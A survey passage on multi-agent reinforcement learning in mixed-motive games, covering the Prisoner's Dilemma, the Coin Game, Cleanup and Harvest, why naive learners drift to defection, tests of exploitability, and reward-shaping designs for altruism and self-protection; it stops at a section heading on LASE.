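# Altruism and self-protection in mixed-motive multi-agent reinforcement learning

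## Mixed-motive games, and what it means to exploit a helpful agent

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents (programs that choose actions) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The agents may all earn the same reward and work as a team, or one agent's gain may be another's loss, as in chess. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) gives a recent example, in which crawlers competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites. They sent so much traffic that some of the sites went down, so none of the crawlers could download from them.

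In a mixed-motive game, an agent that gives something up for a co-player (any other agent in the game, friendly or hostile) can raise the total reward, but a selfish co-player can take the help and return nothing. Exploitation here means that a co-player gains from an agent's helpfulness while leaving it worse off than fair mutual cooperation would. Self-protection is behaviour that limits such gains. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang et al., 2024) describes the goal as "altruistic agents capable of self-protection" and observes that existing methods often struggle to achieve both.

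### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard small model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (act for the joint benefit at some loss to oneself) or defect (take the selfish gain). Each cell below gives the agent's payoff, then the co-player's.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

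The four numbers are conventionally called the temptation (T = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1), and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Defecting earns the agent more whatever the co-player does (5 rather than 3 if the co-player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if it defects). If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

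*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) lists the conditions that make a game like this a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (R > P), being exploited by a defector (R > S), and taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S, here 6 against 5). The players must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear of a defecting partner (P > S), or, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both.

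A player can also work out its security value, the highest average reward it can guarantee itself whatever its co-player does. It finds the worst case for each of its strategies, then picks the strategy whose worst case is best. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, write this value as a maximum over the player's own strategies of a minimum over the co-player's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating guarantees 0 and defecting guarantees 1, so the security value is 1 per round.

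### One hundred rounds

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can let its next move depend on what the other has done. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the opening round and from then on copies the co-player's previous move. The totals over 100 rounds, agent first, are these:

| Agent's strategy | Against always-defect | Against always-cooperate | Against tit-for-tat |
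|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 0, 500 | 300, 300 | 300, 300 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 99, 104 | 300, 300 | 300, 300 |
| **Always defect** | 100, 100 | 500, 0 | 104, 99 |

An agent that helps unconditionally earns 0 against a defector, when it would have earned 100 by defecting. It also gives its co-player a reason to defect, because the co-player gets 500 by defecting and only 300 by cooperating.

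Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat loses the opening round and then defects too, earning 1 point a round, so it finishes one point below what it would have scored by always defecting, however long the game runs. Against another tit-for-tat player, it scores 300, while always defecting would score 104. If every co-player were one of these two types, tit-for-tat would do better on average than always defecting as long as at least about one in 200 of them played tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat also reverses the co-player's incentive to defect, since always cooperating against it yields 300 and always defecting yields 104. However, a co-player that knows which round is the last can still exploit it by cooperating 99 times and then defecting, which wins by 302 to 297.

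People often use altruism, cooperation and reciprocity interchangeably, but the terms have different meanings here. Altruism is giving up some of one's own environmental reward to raise a co-player's. Cooperation is behaviour that serves the joint benefit, and it need not be altruistic. For example, a purely selfish player cooperates with a tit-for-tat player because doing so earns it the most reward. Altruism is also not always cooperative. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, point out that an agent that values almost nothing except its partner's reward may learn behaviour that is bad for itself and wasteful for the pair, such as giving up 3 points to give its partner 1. Reciprocity is cooperating with those who cooperate and stopping with those who defect.

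The example flatters tit-for-tat somewhat. Both players see every move, nobody acts by mistake, and "defect" is a labelled button.

### Games played out in space and time

Richer environments, where actions don't come labelled as cooperation or defection, are usually modelled as Markov games. At each step the environment is in some state, every player chooses an action, and the state and actions together determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. In many of these games a player sees only part of the state. A player's policy is its rule for turning observations into action probabilities. A single step to the left is neither cooperative nor selfish, so Leibo and colleagues treat cooperativeness as a property of whole policies. They choose a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, play them against each other, and use the long-run returns as R, P,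 S and T. If these values satisfy the inequalities above, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) introduced the Coin Game. A red and a blue player move around a five-by-five grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the co-player's colour, the co-player loses 2 points. Cooperating means leaving the other colour alone, and defecting means taking every coin within reach. When both players defect, each coin adds 1 point and half of the coins also subtract 2, so on average the pair earns nothing. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained cooperating and defecting agents and had them play each other. Two cooperators scored 68 each, and two defectors scored 2 each. When a defector played a cooperator, the defector scored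 109 and the cooperator scored −56. The game has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with a harsher penalty for cooperating with a defector.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) presents two larger games for five players. In Cleanup, players earn 1 point for every apple they pick in an orchard, but waste builds up in the water supply and slows the growth of the apples. Each episode starts with slightly too much waste for any apple to grow. A player cooperates by leaving the orchard to clean, and defects by staying to eat the apples that other players' cleaning allows to grow. Kong and colleagues use a smaller version for four players in which the cleaner must walk to each piece of waste instead of clearing it from a distance with a beam, so helping takes more effort.

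In Harvest, cooperation takes restraint rather than the work that Cleanup requires. Apples regrow faster when more unpicked apples are nearby, and a patch never regrows once players have picked it bare. Cooperators leave sparse patches alone, while defectors pick as fast as they can. A two-by-two table can't describe the incentives of five players, so Hughes and colleagues plot what a player would earn by cooperating and by defecting for each possible number of cooperators among the others.

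The sequential Stag Hunt of Kong and colleagues builds on an earlier grid game by Peysakhovich and Lerer. A player can catch a hare alone for 1 point, or join at least one other player in catching a stag worth 10, which the hunters divide equally. Each player leaves the game after one successful hunt. Cooperating means going for the stag and defecting means settling for the hare. The only motive to defect is fear that nobody else will join the hunt, since two hunters who share a stag get 5 points each, more than either would get from a hare. A player who catches a hare gains nothing from a partner left waiting beside the stag. The partner has misplaced its trust but has not been exploited, so good results in the Stag Hunt show little about a method's capacity for self-protection.

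### Why naive learners drift to defection

Most of the agents in this field learn by policy gradient. The agent plays, estimates which of its actions led to more reward than usual, makes those actions slightly more probable, and repeats this many thousands of times. With several agents the simplest approach is to let each one do this alone. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call such an agent a naive learner: it improves its own reward and treats the co-player as a fixed part of the environment. If θ¹ and θ² are the adjustable parameters of the two policies, V¹ is the first agent's expected return and δ is a small step size, its update is

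θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇<sub>θ¹</sub> V¹(θ¹, θ²),

in which θ² counts as a constant.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows where this leads. Let the agent cooperate with probability *p* and the co-player with probability *q*, neither of them remembering past rounds. The agent's expected payoff per round is

V = 1 + 4*q* − *p*(1 + *q*).

Raising *p* changes V at the rate −(1 + *q*), which is negative for every *q*, so each update lowers the agent's probability of cooperating. The co-player's updates do the same to *q*. But the agent's payoff rises with *q* at the rate 4 − *p*, which is at least 3, so every step the co-player takes towards defection lowers the agent's payoff by more than the agent's own step raises it. The naive update omits this loss because it treats *q* as fixed. Two learners that start out cooperating with probability 0.5 each earn 2.25 per round at first, but their payoffs fall to 1 as they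 follow their gradients.

The formula gives the pull towards defection a strength of 2 against a co-player that always cooperates and 1 against one that always defects. A naive learner therefore learns to defect fastest when its co-player always cooperates.

A player that remembers the previous round can punish defection, but this discourages defection only if some player is already punishing it. Early in training, a co-player's moves are close to random and barely depend on what the agent did last, so defecting brings an immediate gain and hardly any later loss. By the time either agent could have learned to reciprocate, both mostly defect, and a lone cooperative move then earns 0 instead of 1.

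Experiments support this account. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners with one round of memory on a version of the game that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The average over 50 runs was −1.98. Lerer and Peysakhovich made conditions as favourable to cooperation as they could, starting every game as though both players had just cooperated and using a policy space that contained tit-for-tat. Cooperation emerged reliably only once they had lowered the temptation to defect so far that cooperating was the better move anyway. They also explain why results from evolution, where tit-for-tat can spread through a population of defectors, do not carry over to paired learners. A rare reciprocator in a population sometimes meets another one and benefits from a long run of cooperation, but learners in a fixed pair only play each other.

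The pattern holds in bigger games. Foerster and colleagues found that naive learners in the Coin Game pick up coins of every colour, and the selfish agents that Hughes and colleagues trained failed to reach good group outcomes in either Cleanup or Harvest. Language models show the same pattern, even though their training text describes a lot of human cooperation. Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train models from several families on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with neutral labels for the moves. All of the models began with rewards above the mutual-defection level and drifted down to it.

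In the Stag Hunt, players can stop cooperating because they doubt each other. Suppose hunting together gives each player a reward of 2, foraging gives 1 and hunting alone gives -3. Hunting is then worthwhile only for a player who is at least 80% sure that its partner will hunt too. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's model, a player below that threshold forages, its partner sees this and becomes less confident too, and both end up foraging although both would prefer to hunt together.

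### Three tests of self-protection

Claims that an agent resists exploitation rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

Of these tests, the fixed-defector test takes the least work to run. It measures the agent's payoff against a defector that never changes. Lerer and Peysakhovich use a version called Safety, which is the agent's score against a defector minus what a defector would have scored in its place. Over the 100 rounds above, always-cooperate gets −100 on this measure and tit-for-tat gets −1. In the Coin Game, their pure cooperator gets −58.

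Testing an agent only against a constant defector can miss weaknesses, however. A variant of tit-for-tat that defects only after two defections in a row scores 98 against always-defect, just 2 points less than it would get by defecting throughout, so it looks safe. But a co-player that alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers the punishment and wins by 400 to 150. The agent's 150 is well above the 100 that its security value guarantees over the same number of rounds, so scoring above the security value does not prove that an agent has escaped exploitation. The natural benchmark here is the 300 it would get from mutual cooperation.

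The trained-exploiter test can reveal such weaknesses. The experimenter freezes the agent, trains a selfish learner against it, and measures what both earn. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this in the Coin Game, where learners facing a frozen pure cooperator learned to exploit it. Piche and colleagues applied the same test to language models and found that a small model could learn to exploit a much larger frozen one. A successful exploiter shows that the agent can be exploited, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it can't be, because the learner may have searched poorly. Lerer and Peysakhovich saw a hint of this problem when their learners faced a frozen defector, which took the coins so quickly that an untrained learner had trouble learning anything.

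The incentive test is whether someone choosing the co-player's algorithm before the game starts would profit by choosing one that exploits the agent. DiGiovanni and Tewari call an agent non-exploitable, roughly, if a co-player cannot get more than its fair share by using a strategy that holds the agent below a fair value. Foerster and colleagues ran a related experiment, checking whether a player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would earn more by switching to a different learning rule.

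The game of Chicken shows what this test adds. In the version that DiGiovanni and Tewari use, two players who both yield get 0.5 each, and two who both insist get 0. If only one insists, it gets 1 and the player who yields gets 0.25. By taking turns they could average 0.625 each. Suppose an agent learns the best response to whatever its co-player does. If the co-player insists in every round, the agent learns to yield, and from then on the co-player gets 1 per round and the agent gets 0.25. The agent does well on the fixed-defector test, since 0.25 is better than the 0 it would get by insisting too. It also receives its full security value, and it could not do better against this co-player. But it fails the incentive test, because by adapting it gives the co-player a higher payoff for insisting than for taking turns.

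To pass, the agent would have to refuse such terms. If the co-player has truly committed itself, refusing leaves both players with 0. A policy of refusing benefits the agent only if whoever chooses the co-player's algorithm knows about the policy beforehand.

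## Fixed concern for others: agents that always count their co-players' rewards

One way to stop agents drifting towards defection is to change the reward they learn from. Suppose one company runs every robot in a warehouse. Its engineers can add the other robots' scores to the reward each robot learns to maximise, so a robot that blocks its neighbours lowers its own reward too. This removes the dilemma itself, so no robot has to spot defectors, remember past rounds or punish anyone.

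The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how well this can work. As before, let the agent cooperate with probability *p* and the co-player with probability *q*. The two expected payoffs add up to

2 + 3*p* + 3*q* − 2*pq*.

If both players learn from this sum, raising *p* changes the agent's reward at the rate 3 − 2*q*, which is at least 1 whatever the co-player does. The same naive update that brought both players down to 1 point per round now brings them up to 3.

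The argument holds only if the designers control every agent, or nearly every one. An agent with this kind of reward counts its co-player's score even when that co-player is a selfish stranger. How much the agent loses by this depends on the form of its concern and on the game's payoffs.

### Three ways to build in concern

Under team reward, every agent learns from the average reward of the whole group. This is one end of a sliding scale that Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, call reward exchange. Each of *n* agents keeps a share *s* of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others, so agent *i* ends up with

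R′<sub>i</sub> = *s* R<sub>i</sub> + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> R<sub>j</sub>.

Agents are selfish at *s* = 1 and have a team reward at *s* = 1/*n*. With two players, only the ratio of the two shares affects behaviour, so the agent acts as if its utility were its own reward plus *a* times the other's, where *a* = (1 − *s*)/*s*.

Even when co-players are cooperative, team reward has a drawback: much of what an agent receives has nothing to do with its own actions. Hughes and colleagues point out that this gets worse as the group grows. They add that designers may lack access to everyone's rewards, for example because of privacy, and that agents trained on a group reward overfit to the co-players they trained with.

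Social value orientation comes from social psychology, where it describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turn the division into an angle. If r<sub>i</sub> is the agent's reward and r̄ is the average reward of the others, then

θ = arctan(r̄ / r<sub>i</sub>), and U<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> − *w* |θ<sup>target</sup> − θ|.

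The agent loses utility whenever the actual division differs from its target, at a rate set by *w*. A target of 0° means only the agent should earn, 45° means an equal split, and 90° means only the others should earn. Other researchers use the same name for a plain weighted sum of the two rewards, which again uses the weight *a*.

Inequity aversion penalises differences in reward. Hughes and colleagues took the formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

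U<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> − α/(N − 1) × Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> max(r<sub>j</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> max(r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>, 0).

The α term is a penalty for having less reward than other players (loosely, envy), and the β term is a penalty for having more (guilt). Players collect rewards at different times during a game, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

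### What a fixed weight does when the co-player defects

The thresholds in this part are derived from the payoffs, not measured in experiments. The derivations treat each round separately and take the co-player's move as given, much as a naive learner does.

Take an agent whose utility is its own reward plus *a* times the co-player's. If the co-player cooperates, cooperating gives the agent R + *a*R and defecting gives it T + *a*S. If the co-player defects, cooperating gives S + *a*T and defecting gives P + *a*P. The agent therefore cooperates

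- with a cooperator when *a* ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),
- with a defector when *a* ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, these thresholds are 2/3 and 1/4.

| Weight on the co-player's reward | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 1/4** | Defects | Defects |
| **Between 1/4 and 2/3** | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Above 2/3** | Cooperates | Cooperates |

In the middle row, the agent reverses reciprocity by cooperating with defectors and defecting on cooperators. It does this because it gives up only 1 point to give a defector 4, but 2 points to give a cooperator 3. Above a weight of 2/3, the agent cooperates unconditionally, so a constant defector can exploit it in every round. The same thing happens in bigger games, where a lone team-reward agent among selfish ones can end up doing all the cleaning.

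Different payoffs can remove the perverse middle row, but they don't produce reciprocity either. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*, whatever the other player does. Then T = *b*, R = *b* − *c*, P = 0 and S = −*c*, and both thresholds equal *c*/*b*. An agent helps everyone if its weight is above *c*/*b* and no one if its weight is below it, so no fixed weight can make it help only those who help.

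In some games, a fixed weight on the co-player's reward can still protect the agent from defectors. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = −1, the agent cooperates with a cooperator if the weight is above 1/4, and with a defector only if it is above 3/2. Any weight between these thresholds gives conditional cooperation, because an agent that helps a defector loses 3 points and gives it only 2. But the designer gets this protection only if the game happens to have suitable payoffs. Mutual defection also remains stable, so the agent's choice depends on what it expects of the co-player, including how altruistic it believes the co-player is.

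In theory, inequity aversion produces conditional cooperation in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which no fixed weight does. An agent that defects on a cooperator finishes 5 points ahead, and guilt reduces its utility to 5 − 5β, so it prefers to cooperate when β is at least 0.4. An agent facing a defector is never ahead, so guilt gives it no reason to cooperate, and envy gives it another reason to defect.

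A group has to reach cooperation first, however. With guilt but no envy, a naive learner's probability of cooperating rises only while the co-player cooperates with a probability above 1/(5β − 1), which is one half for β = 0.6. Guilt in effect turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, where a player cooperates if enough others already do.

### The early experiments

Concern for others works best in a real Stag Hunt, which Peysakhovich and Lerer studied. In their earlier example, a selfish player had to be at least 80% sure that its partner would hunt stag before doing so itself. If the player also counts its partner's reward with weight *a*, the required confidence falls to 80%/(1 + *a*), so an agent that values both rewards equally needs only 40%. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that adding the partner's reward makes a pair more likely to settle on the good outcome. Changing only one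 of the two agents can be enough.

Hughes and colleagues ran five-player experiments in Cleanup and Harvest, which are harder than the Stag Hunt because a free rider gains in them but not in the Stag Hunt. They gave agents either a guilt term or an envy term. When all five agents in Cleanup had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's total reward was high. Guilt helped much less in Harvest, where who is ahead at a given moment depends on the exact layout of the apples and is weak evidence of who has picked too many.

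Envy had the opposite pattern. It didn't help in Cleanup, but it brought a large improvement in Harvest, even when only one agent in five had it. Players in both games can fire a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target, and envious agents can narrow the gap by punishing players who are ahead. Those players are mostly the ones who overpick, so the punishment makes overpicking less rewarding. This method is wasteful because the group loses a huge amount of reward to fines.

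Part of the benefit seems to have come from timing. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, the benefit disappeared. Overpicking brings a reward now and a loss much later, and a learner has trouble connecting the two. If the penalty is immediate, the learner doesn't have to.

Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because guilt worked only when most of the group had it. This evidence is indirect, since it shows that cooperation fails when guilty agents are scarce, but not how much a selfish player can take from one. In a smaller, more direct experiment, two agents sat in separate rooms, and one had all the apples and a button that sent its uneaten apples to the other. Selfish agents had no reason to press the button. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, although doing so could only lose them apples and the other agent had done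 nothing for them.

McKee and colleagues asked whether all agents in a population should have the same degree of concern for others. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate apple patches. Some populations had the same target angle for every agent, while others had targets that varied around an average. The table gives the group's total reward and, in brackets, an equality score from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all get the same).

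| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| **All at 0° (selfish)** | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| **All at 45° (equal split)** | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| **All at 90° (altruistic)** | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| **Mixed, average 45°** | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| **Mixed, average 75°** | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Populations of pure altruists earned a lot but divided it very unequally. Every agent's goal was for others to earn, but some agents had to eat the apples, so most did the supporting work while a few specialised in eating them. The mixed populations with an average of 75° avoided this inequality and did far better in Cleanup.

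McKee and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity, but they trained no uniform population at 75°, so it may come from a milder target instead. At 45°, where they trained both uniform and mixed populations, mixing made little difference. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but had no significant effect of that kind in Cleanup.

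They also looked closely at one mixed population in each game, in which every agent had some concern for others. In Cleanup, agents with higher, more altruistic targets cleaned significantly more. In both games, the higher an agent's target, the more its co-players tended to earn relative to it.

### How much concern a game needs

Early researchers mostly chose the strength of concern by trial and error. Willis and colleagues try to measure how much concern a game requires. They define the game's self-interest level, *s*\*, as the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while every agent still prefers to cooperate. For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the agents need *a* = 2/3, so each can keep 60% of its own reward. A low level means the incentive to defect is strong.

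Larger games can't be worked out on paper, so Willis and colleagues estimate this value by training agents. They first train selfish agents, adding players one at a time until the environment is full. Then they lower *s* in steps and look for the largest value at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best they measured. The test is demanding because the agents have to unlearn their selfish behavior.

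With seven players in a version of Harvest, the total reward averaged 295 at *s* = 0.33 and 540 at *s* = 0.29, so the self-interest level lies between those two values. For Cleanup, it lies between 0.25 and 0.29. A team reward would correspond to a lower value, *s* = 0.14. At the estimated levels, an agent counts each co-player's reward at 40% of its own in Harvest and 50% in Cleanup. These estimates come from five training runs per game, and Willis and colleagues say that longer training or more runs might shift them slightly.

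When they trained new agents without the gradual build-up, the estimated level also did better than a full team reward in both games. They attribute this to an agent being able to tell more easily which of its actions led to reward when it keeps more of its own.

The method also showed that Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game, is not a real dilemma, although some mushrooms benefit the eater and others benefit the group. Sharing rewards did not help, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, and even selfish agents do better in the long run by eating the ones that benefit everybody.

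The self-interest level is the wrong guide for protecting an agent, because an agent set to it is designed to keep cooperating when its co-players don't. Willis and colleagues look for the degree of sharing at which cooperation is the better choice whatever the others do. That degree must pass both thresholds described above, including the one for cooperating with defectors.

### Fairness as the objective

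A group can earn a high total while some members get almost nothing, as happened with the pure altruists. Several designs therefore replace the sum of rewards with a measure that falls when rewards are unequal. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) uses proportional fairness, an idea from telecommunication network management. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own long-run reward plus α times the logarithms of the others'. An increase from 1 to 2 then counts as much as an increase from 50 to 100, so the agents gain most by helping whoever has least.

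Xu and colleagues derive the weight at which mutual cooperation becomes stable. It is the earlier threshold with logarithms in place of payoffs:

α ≥ (log T − log R)/(log R − log S).

They do not derive the matching condition for cooperating with a defector, which by the same steps is α ≥ (log P − log S)/(log T − log P). Logarithms need positive payoffs, which rules out a sucker's payoff of 0, but adding 1 to every payoff gives 6, 4, 2 and 1. The thresholds are then about 0.29 for cooperating with a cooperator and 0.63 for cooperating with a defector, and any weight between them produces conditional cooperation. With a plain weighted sum, the thresholds in the same game were in the reverse order, so no weight produced conditional cooperation.

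This protection depends on where the payoff scale starts. If one adds 10 to every payoff instead of 1, the thresholds become 0.55 and 0.31, and the agent again helps defectors and defects on cooperators. Adding a constant doesn't change the players' selfish incentives, so a designer could hardly rely on it for protection.

The proportional fairness objective worked well for sharing work within a group. Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Cleanup, each giving full weight to the others' rewards. The agents ate about 120 apples per episode with proportional fairness, spread fairly evenly, but only about 40 with an ordinary team reward, under which just two of the seven learned to harvest. When the researchers compared different weights, 0.7 gave the highest total and full weight did worse, which fits Willis and colleagues' finding that complete sharing isn't ideal. Xu and colleagues concede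 that apples grew back so fast in their setting that seven agents put little pressure on the supply.

An earlier design by Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, has separate settings for altruism and fairness. For two players with positive rewards, the utility is

U = (α r<sub>self</sub><sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α) r<sub>other</sub><sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>.

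α is the weight on the agent's own reward. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, and as ρ falls, the poorer player's reward counts for more. The agents apply the formula to the rewards that follow an action, whereas inequity-averse agents look at what each player has already earned.

Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup in which half of all cleaning attempts failed. Both agents did a substantial share of the cleaning in nine out of ten runs, compared with two out of ten for inequity aversion and none for team reward. Raising the altruism setting increased cleaning, and raising the fairness setting spread the work more evenly. Wei and colleagues also report that their agents tend not to punish free riders.

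*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) changes the gradient update and leaves the rewards as they are. Each agent computes one gradient for its own return and one for the group's average return. If the two conflict, the agent follows the gradient of whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return. An agent that has fallen behind therefore improves its own return as far as it can without reducing the group's.

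The resulting rewards were much more equal than under team reward. Kim and Sycara measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same. It fell from 0.56 to 0.22 in Cleanup, and from 0.47 to 0.01 in a Coin Game where 15 out of 16 coins were the same colour.

They also prove that, for small enough steps, an agent's update lowers neither return, and that the gap between the two closes over time. But the proof that the gap closes assumes that all the agents use the method and that conflicts keep recurring. Otherwise an agent can get stuck, as in the memoryless Prisoner's Dilemma, where it has only one parameter, *p*, and the two gradients always pull it in opposite directions. Removing the conflicting part leaves nothing, so the agent's rate of cooperation never changes, even against a constant defector.

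### Unequal players and hidden rewards

An inequity-averse agent feels guilt or envy when rewards differ, as if the difference showed that someone had behaved badly. That can be wrong if the players are unequal to begin with. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give the example of two prisoners, the second of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If the first cooperates and the second defects, the first gets three years and the second gets five. The exploiter is worse off than its victim, so an inequity-averse victim would feel guilt when it ought to feel envy.

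The error changes what agents learn. Demir and colleagues ran Harvest with ten agents, five of which earned 0.5 per apple and five 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the penalty for being behind was so large that the low earners stopped moving. Under social value orientation, they targeted the high earners with a beam that temporarily removes a player from the game, because this narrowed the gap.

The correction is to measure each agent's reward against its own range, from its lowest running total so far to its highest. In the prisoners' case, the victim then scores 0 and the exploiter 1, as they should. Demir and colleagues also let designers give stronger concern to agents with more power over the environment, and let agents learn how others are doing from the players they can see. With these changes, the low earners no longer targeted the high earners. However, the method relies on agents reporting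 their scores truthfully, and a selfish co-player would have a reason to claim it was doing badly.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, remove the need for such reports. During training, each agent sees the others' observations and actions but never their rewards. It learns a model of its own reward and applies it to the others to estimate what it would have earned in their place. It then feeds these estimates into an ordinary social preference such as inequity aversion.

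In Cleanup with five agents, selfish learners collected a total of 248. Agents that saw one another's true rewards and added them to their own collected 1,530, but the poorest agent got nothing. Inequity-averse agents collected 1,353 when they worked from estimates, and the poorest got 252. When they saw the true rewards, they collected only 964. Mohamed and colleagues think the true rewards misled these agents, because a player that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though new apples are about to grow for the cleaner. Their own version avoids this by adding an estimate of what each player is about to earn.

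The estimates worked less well elsewhere. In Harvest with seven agents, the best learners without access to true rewards collected 416, while the best with access collected 744. When agents in Cleanup could see only part of the map, the version with inequity aversion failed because its forecasts of how the others would do became misleading.

When rewards are hidden, a co-player can't exploit an agent by misreporting its own score. But the agent's concern for others stays fixed. If it correctly estimates the reward a free rider gets from apples, it still counts that reward as a reason to keep cleaning.

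### Tests with selfish outsiders

Most of these designs have been tested only in groups where every agent shares the concern for others. The table shows which of the main experiments included selfish agents.

| Work | Selfish outsiders in the main experiments |
|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Yes, selfish agents learning in the same group |
| McKee and colleagues | No, only agents from the same population |
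| Wei and colleagues | No |
| Kim and Sycara | No |
| Willis and colleagues | Yes, but frozen ones that could not learn to exploit |
| Xu and colleagues | No |
| Demir and colleagues | No |
| Mohamed and colleagues | No |

The lone envious agent in Harvest is the most encouraging case, since it restrained four selfish learners. But Hughes and colleagues plot results only for the whole group, so we can't tell whether the envious agent, which gave up reward to punish the others, earned less than they did.

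Willis and colleagues mixed agents that had learned to cooperate through reward exchange with selfish agents in every proportion, and recorded what each kind earned over 225 episodes per mix. In Harvest, an agent earned more by defecting than by cooperating, however many of the others cooperated. These agents therefore fail the incentive test, because someone adding an agent to a cooperative group would do better by making it a defector.

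None of the main experiments tested these agents against a trained exploiter. An agent whose weight is above both thresholds chooses the same moves as the pure cooperators that learners exploited in the Coin Game, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

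## Concern that depends on treatment: sharing rewards only with helpful co-players

A fixed weight counts a free rider's reward as much as a partner's. One remedy is to give each co-player its own weight and adjust it according to how that co-player behaves, so that the agent can be generous to those who help it and selfish towards the rest. Kong and colleagues built an agent that does this, called LASE (Learning to balance Altruism and Self-interest based on Empathy).

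LASE implements concern through gifting, in which an agent transfers part of its own reward to a co-player. A gift changes the reward that the co-player learns from as well as the agent's own, whereas a fixed weight on others' rewards changes only the agent's. A co-player that receives gifts for helping therefore has a selfish reason to help.

### Gifts that cost the giver

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) tested gifting with ten agents in Harvest. Each agent could fire a beam that gave 1 point, split equally among the agents it reached. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver lost the point that the others gained. Under two other rules, gifts came from a separate budget and did not reduce the giver's reward. The budget was 40 points per episode under one rule and 1 point for every two apples the agent picked under the other.

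Only zero-sum gifting helped. Agents with a free gifting budget overpicked apples for about 2,000 training episodes before they recovered, just like agents that couldn't gift. The zero-sum agents dipped only briefly and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes earlier. It's hard to say how much of this came from rewarding restraint. The agents couldn't tell each other apart, so they had no way to favour helpful ones. The zero-sum agents also started using a beam that temporarily removes players earlier in training, which also leaves fewer players picking apples.

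Gifting also helps when agents avoid cooperating for fear that others won't. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev et al., 2021) found that gifting made selfish learners in risky coordination games more likely to settle on the outcome that is best for everyone.

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that these gifts are numbers added to the recipient's reward signal, not objects that a player can pick up and use. They can influence a co-player only if its designer lets gifts from other agents count as reward.

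LASE follows the zero-sum rule. At each step, agent *i* gives co-player *j* a share w<sub>ij</sub> of the reward it has just received and keeps the remainder, w<sub>ii</sub>. It then learns from what it kept plus what others gave it:

r<sub>i</sub><sup>total</sup> = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ji</sub> r<sub>j</sub>.

With *N* players, no co-player can receive a share above 1/(*N* − 1).

### How LASE estimates friendliness

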